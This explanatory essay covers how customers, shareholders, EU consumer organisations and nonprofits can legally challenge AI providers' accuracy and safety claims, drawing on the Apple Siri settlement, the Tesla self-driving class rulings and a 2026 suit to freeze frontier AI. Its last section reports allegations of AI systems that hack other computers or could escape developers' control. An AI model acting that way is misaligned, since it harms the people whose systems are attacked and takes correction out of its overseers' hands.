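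A regulator is therefore more likely to punish an old accuracy claim than to help a deployer choose a current model. Regulators, like pooled audits, are better suited to checking claims about safety practices. Long after GPT-5.3-Codex was withdrawn, officials in Brussels or California could still examine whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework.

Because of the delay, a hospital or software firm that suspects a false claim should also save the provider's documentation, the exact questions and answers, the model version and the dates. It may be impossible to run the test again by the time an official asks for these records. The Commission can fine a provider for conduct up to five years old, and each formal step it takes restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

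## Suing as a group

Unlike a regulator, which can ignore a complaint, a court has to deal with a lawsuit. Few customers could afford to sue an AI provider alone, and most have lost too little to make it worthwhile. In an American class action, a few claimants represent everyone with a similar claim, and their lawyers usually pay the costs in return for a share of any money recovered.

Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month, and 200,000 people subscribe for two months because of a false accuracy figure. If each lost $40, nobody would hire a lawyer alone, but their combined loss would be $8 million. Lawyers who recovered all of it for a 25% fee would earn $2 million.

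Everyone who fits the class description is a member and is bound by the result unless they opt out. This deals with free-riding, because each member, including those who have never heard of the case, contributes $10 of their $40 to the lawyers' fee. A subscriber who opts out to avoid the fee also gives up the other $30.

The lawyers can therefore afford tests that no customer would buy. If they expected to spend $800,000, including $200,000 on a test as large as the dosing test, they would need at least a 40% chance of winning to break even. But if people had to sign up to join the suit and only 4% did, the claim would be worth $320,000 and the fee would be $80,000, less than half the cost of the test.

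Lawyers compete to sue first, even while customers wait for one another to act. A customer sued Apple in March 2025 over its advertising of AI features, and Law360 reports that seven related cases followed. The judge eventually put three law firms in charge. This competition makes it likely that somebody will sue over a large loss, but lawyers have little reason to sue over a dangerous false claim if customers lost little money.

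### Loss, falsehood and reliance

To have standing, the claimants must first show that the company's conduct harmed them. Apple's customers argued that its advertising led them to pay a premium for their iPhones, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). A chatbot subscriber could make the same argument, but someone who uses the free version would struggle to show any financial loss.

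False claims about catastrophic risk are even harder to sue over. If a provider understated the chance that its model would help someone build a weapon, its subscribers would still have received the chatbot they paid for. They could argue that they would have avoided the company if they had known, but a court might well find this loss too speculative.

Next, the claimants have to identify a specific false statement. American courts distinguish statements of fact from "puffery", sales talk too vague or boastful for a reasonable buyer to rely on. "The safest model yet" might count as puffery, while "fewer than 1% of dosing answers are wrong" would not. OpenAI's figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims is also specific, but it may be literally true of its internal evaluations. Anthropic's "low rather than very low" is a judgement, so claimants would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't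 believe it or had hidden facts that undermined it.

They also need to connect the statement to their purchase, which lawyers call reliance. Some laws require each buyer to prove this. Alston & Bird's *Class Action & MDL Roundup* (2025) describes an appeals panel that rejected a class in a fraud case because West Virginia law requires proof of reliance, which would vary from person to person. But under California's consumer laws, a court can infer that the whole class relied on a statement if the whole class was exposed to it and a reasonable buyer would have considered it important.

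AI safety claims are especially vulnerable at this point. Providers publish many of them in technical reports that most subscribers have probably never opened.

### Tesla and the problem of who saw the claim

A judge has to certify the class before the case can go ahead on everyone's behalf. The class must have enough members, their shared questions must outweigh their individual ones, and the people representing them must have claims like theirs. Tesla customers have both won and lost rulings on certification.

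Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two packages of Tesla driving software, one of them called Full Self-Driving. The company's website said its cars had the hardware needed to drive themselves, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the United States. LoSavio says both statements misled him, which Tesla denies.

In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let buyers sue together over the hardware statement, but not over Musk's prediction (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel*, 2025). She reasoned that the hardware statement had been on the website for almost eight years, while Musk had made the prediction only four times and there was no evidence that it had ever appeared there.

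Tesla objected that few people had read its description of the self-driving package. In December 2019, more than 11 million people visited its site, but only about 14,000 visited the page about its self-driving features. Lin answered that most visitors weren't there to buy the software. Tesla sells directly to customers and doesn't use traditional advertising, so she thought almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read Tesla's description of it.

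The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out her order on October 16, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges saw too many individual questions about what buyers had read. They did not decide whether Tesla's statement was false. The case continues, but for now thousands of buyers cannot pursue it together. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard. The court does not seem to have answered yet.

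This ruling is a serious obstacle to suing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are all based in California. If a court won't assume that people read about an expensive driving package before buying it, it is unlikely to assume that people read a safety report before paying $20 for a chatbot. Claimants would have a better chance with a statement that every buyer sees, such as one on the payment page. Lin drew a similar comparison with product labels.

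The statement also has to be false for the whole class. Tesla argued that its hardware had changed several times, but Lin accepted expert evidence that the sensors in every version worked poorly in bad weather. A chatbot provider could replace its model during the two months in the example, so subscribers would need to find a fault common to all the models they had used.

### Arbitration clauses and liability caps

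Many customers have already agreed not to join a class action. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American consumers required most disputes to go to "final and binding arbitration", in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Customers had to bring their claims "on an individual basis only", a condition called a class waiver. They could opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms required disputes to go to courts in San Francisco. Providers change these terms, so a customer's options depend on the version they accepted.

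An arbitration clause can greatly reduce the number of users who can sue as a group. Even before the appeal, Lin's classes in the Tesla case covered only people who had bought the software before Tesla introduced its clause in May 2017 or had opted out of it. If 1% of the 200,000 chatbot subscribers had opted out, their losses would total $80,000. A 25% fee would be $20,000, too little to interest most lawyers.

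The US Supreme Court upheld class waivers for consumers in 2011 and for businesses in 2013, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*. In that case, merchants wanted to show that American Express had broken competition law. The expert analysis they needed would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no merchant could recover more than $38,549. The court enforced the waiver anyway. A hospital with a similar clause would face much the same problem if it had to pay $200,000 for the dosing test to recover $150,000.

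Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company normally has to pay a fee for each one, which can pressure it to settle. But the lawyers have to sign up every customer separately, and many companies' terms now require such claims to proceed in small batches.

Another way around a waiver is to ask for an order instead of money. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot take away a customer's right to seek a public injunction, an order that protects the general public from an unlawful practice. A subscriber could use this right to try to stop a false advertisement, but the lawyers would have no recovered money to share.

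Liability caps make little difference to people with small losses. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms limited its liability to $100 or the amount paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, so the cap would not affect a $40 claim. Caps matter more to businesses. Anthropic's commercial terms limit liability to a customer's fees for the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. If a hospital had paid $60,000 in that period and lost $150,000 by relying on a false dosing claim, it could recover at most $60,000. California law does not let a company use such a cap to avoid liability for its own fraud, but the hospital would have to prove fraud.

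### Why the 40 hospitals make a poor class

Forty hospitals would probably be enough for a class, because courts in the Ninth Circuit routinely find 40 members sufficient. If each lost $150,000, their losses would total $6 million, enough to attract a lawyer.

The hospitals would struggle more to meet the requirement that shared questions outweigh individual ones. One hospital may have negotiated a promise about accuracy, while another may have bought the model through a software firm and have no contract with the provider. A third may have agreed to arbitration. At some hospitals, pharmacists may have checked every answer and caught all the mistakes.

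A recent insurance case suggests how a court might respond. Drivers accused their insurer of using a formula that undervalued their wrecked cars. Inside Class Actions (2025) reports that a divided Ninth Circuit panel refused to let them sue as a class because using the formula did not by itself break the insurance contract, so each driver's own loss mattered. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to find expert evidence that some members of a proposed class were unharmed. An AI provider could easily do this if some hospitals had caught the errors.

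Members may also have to prove their injuries later in the case, even if they never appear in court. Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026) describes a "landmark" Ninth Circuit opinion on what absent members must show before trial.

The hospitals could still hire one lawyer and sue together under their own names. They would share the cost of the test and avoid class certification. But only the hospitals that signed up would pay or recover damages, so each could again wait for others to go first. Each hospital that joined would also be openly suing its supplier.

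### What Apple's customers will collect

Apple announced several AI improvements to Siri, its voice assistant, in June 2024 and advertised them with its new iPhones. The phones went on sale that autumn without the improvements, and Apple later delayed some until 2026. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to settle the resulting class action. According to Loeb & Loeb (2026), the customers' lawyers said they knew of no earlier false-advertising case about a high-profile AI marketing campaign.

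Apple was easier to sue than most AI providers would be, because its customers had all paid for their phones, about 37 million in total, and anyone could see whether the features had arrived. Some customers still objected that their claims were worth more than others', but the judge found that the missing features had the same value on every eligible phone.

The settlement does not establish that Apple misled anyone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) says the settlement is not an admission of liability. The order also bars anyone from using evidence about the settlement to prove wrongdoing in another case.

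Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) reports that the lawyers expect about $70 million, or 28% of the $250 million settlement. That leaves around $180 million before administrative costs. Customers must file a claim for each phone. The payment is meant to be $25 per phone, rising to at most $95 if few people claim. Customers who do nothing get no money but still lose the right to sue.

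Most people who are entitled to money from a settlement never ask for it. In *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), the FTC studied 149 settlements. In the median case that required people to file claims, 9% of them did. The average was only 4% when larger cases counted for more. Applying different claim rates to Apple's $180 million gives the following payments:

| Share of phones claimed for | Number of phones | Payment per phone |
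|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 million | $95, the maximum |
| 9% | 3.3 million | about $54 |
| 19% | 7.2 million | $25 |
| 100% | 37 million | about $5 |

The judge understood that payments were unlikely to reach $95, which implies that the parties expected claims for more than about 5% of the phones. If everyone claimed, the lawyers would receive about $1.90 per phone and the customer about $5.

The judge set the final hearing for September 29, 2027, more than three years after Apple announced the features, so no customer will be paid before then.

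### Shareholders have an easier route

Investors can sue when a company's false statements about AI inflate its share price. They usually avoid the problem that stopped Tesla's customers, because in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court let courts presume that a public company's share price reflects its public statements. An investor who bought at that price can use this presumption without having read the statement.

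These suits are becoming more common. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 about AI in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023. CRA (2026), a consulting firm, identified 87 suits between 2021 and March 2026 that alleged false or misleading statements about AI. Cornerstone counted only 67 from 2021 to June 2026, so the two firms must define an AI case differently.

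| Suits about AI, first half of 2026 | Cornerstone's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of shareholder class actions, excluding those over mergers | 13% |
| Fall in the companies' market value when the alleged problems emerged | $385 billion |
| Share of that fall across all shareholder class actions | 73% |

The $385 billion is how much the companies' value fell over a few days. It isn't an estimate of damages, because share prices fall for many reasons and the investors still have to prove their case.

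Common allegations in AI-related shareholder class actions include "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do, and failing to disclose risks, according to Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* reports that these suits settle more often than other shareholder suits and that courts dismiss them less often. Cooley (2026) reports that shareholder suits in general produced more and larger settlements in the first half of the year. But a settlement doesn't show that the company's claim was false, and the money goes to investors, not to the product's users.

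Shareholder suits could become more useful for contesting safety claims as AI developers list their shares. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, when it filed an amended registration statement. Companies use this document to inform investors before selling them shares. If it contains an important false statement, investors who bought the shares can generally sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

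The same rules encourage companies to warn investors about everything that might go wrong. In its document, Anthropic acknowledges that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. An investor would find it hard to argue later that Anthropic had hidden this risk. Warnings to investors can therefore be more candid than product announcements, and a customer who doubts a safety claim should compare the two.

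### Whether these suits deter

Apple's payment was less than $7 per phone. If its advertising had let it charge $25 more for each of the 37 million phones, it would have gained $925 million and paid back 27% of that. Nobody has established that the premium was $25, and Apple also had legal costs and bad publicity. But a company that expected to settle on similar terms might still find exaggeration profitable, especially since many false claims never lead to a lawsuit.

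Low claim rates don't necessarily weaken deterrence. Apple doesn't get back any unclaimed part of its $250 million settlement, so it pays the same amount whether 4% or 40% of customers file claims. A settlement that returned unclaimed money would cost the company much less and deter less.

Tesla's customers first sued in September 2022, but the company kept the hardware statement on its website until August 2024, three months after a judge allowed the claims about it to proceed. The ruling may have prompted Tesla to remove the statement, but the threat of a lawsuit had not been enough to make it do so earlier.

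Shareholder suits provide better evidence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit made them harder to bring. *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Justin Hopkins, 2018) compares companies in that court's region with companies elsewhere, and finds that misreporting increased where suits had become harder to bring. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had kept some companies honest. But company accounts are subject to detailed rules and yearly audits, so false figures in them are easier to expose than false claims about a model's safety.

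### Europe's approved organisations

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, adopted in 2020, relies on organisations rather than lawyers seeking a fee to bring cases. An approved organisation, called a qualified entity, can sue a company on behalf of consumers. To sue in another member state, it must be a nonprofit that has publicly worked to protect consumers for at least 12 months. It must also be independent of anyone, except consumers, who has a financial interest in the case. Many consumer organisations qualify, and member states can approve public bodies too.

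The organisation can ask for compensation or an injunction. To get an injunction, it doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company acted deliberately or carelessly. This removes the first obstacle that American claimants face and would help most with safety claims that are false but have not yet hurt anyone.

The directive applies only to breaches of listed EU laws that harm, or may harm, consumers as a group. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list from August 2, 2026. For example, a consumer organisation could now sue over an AI system that illegally manipulates people. It would do better to challenge a false accuracy figure in an advertisement under the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, which covers misleading advertising and was already on the list.

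Member states decide whether consumers must opt in to a compensation case or are included unless they opt out. People who live in another member state always have to opt in. Germany requires everyone to opt in, while the Netherlands normally includes Dutch residents automatically. If the 200,000 subscribers had each lost €40 and only 4% opted in, the case would be worth €320,000.

The organisation must raise the money for the case and normally pays the other side's costs if it loses. Consumers pay at most a modest joining fee. Member states must try to keep costs from blocking these cases, for instance through public funding or reduced court fees. Austria's partly state-funded VKI has long sued companies on consumers' behalf.

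Where national law allows it, commercial investors can fund a case in return for part of the compensation. The directive forbids them to influence the case in ways that harm consumers' interests or to fund a case against their own competitor. In Germany their share is limited to 10%, which would be €800,000 if all 200,000 subscribers joined but only €32,000 if 4% did. Few investors would risk the cost of a lawsuit for €32,000, so a German organisation with a case like this would need money from donors, members or taxpayers.

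The directive protects individual consumers, so it would not help the 40 hospitals. Some countries go further than the directive, and the Dutch procedure can also cover businesses. Hospitals there could in principle sue through a foundation set up for the purpose, but they would have to show that their claims were similar enough to decide together.

### The nonprofits that want AI development stopped

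On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued five AI developers in San Francisco without seeking damages. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of endangering the public. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

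Most of the challenges described so far accuse a company of making its product sound better or safer than it is. This complaint instead relies on the companies' own warnings being true, and says, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and cites the passage about insurance in Anthropic's registration statement. It disputes only one safety claim, that the companies can keep developing the technology responsibly, and says they have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm.

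California's Unfair Competition Law requires the nonprofits, as private claimants, to first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. According to Swenson, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The companies will probably reply that some of these groups normally campaign about AI.

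They must then show that the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report on a small news site, lists the five practices the complaint objects to:

- building AI that improves itself
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
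- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The complaint also calls this conduct a public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health. The nonprofits cite past incidents as well as future harm, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gives them strong evidence on hacking. Their claim about human extinction is much harder to prove in court, because an executive's estimate of 25% is only an opinion about the future.

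Even if the nonprofits prove all this, they would still have to persuade a judge that halting development is a suitable remedy. The judge might prefer a narrower order, such as requiring stronger barriers around models during testing. A halt would need a workable definition of which models count as new or advanced, and someone to check that the companies complied. Florida and a group of eight other states have asked courts for narrower limits on OpenAI's development of new models.

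Without damages, there is no shared payout to pay the lawyers from. The nonprofits and their donors have to cover the costs, unless the lawyers work for free or agree to be paid only if they win. One of the legal teams, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is also a nonprofit. If the suit succeeds, California law lets the judge order the companies to pay the nonprofits' legal fees because the case benefited the public. Those fees would depend mainly on the hours worked, so the lawyers have less to gain than in a class action worth billions.

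An order would affect everyone who uses the companies' models, including people who would rather have the next version. Unlike Apple's customers, who could leave their settlement, a Claude subscriber could not opt out of an injunction against Anthropic. The companies also face legal pressure not to slow down. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

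No ruling on the nonprofits' suit had been reported by November 13, and the companies had not filed a response. If the case survives their first attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits could demand internal records, as California could in its own suit against OpenAI. Records of how each company tests and contains its models could help show whether the companies have no realistic plan, as the complaint charges.
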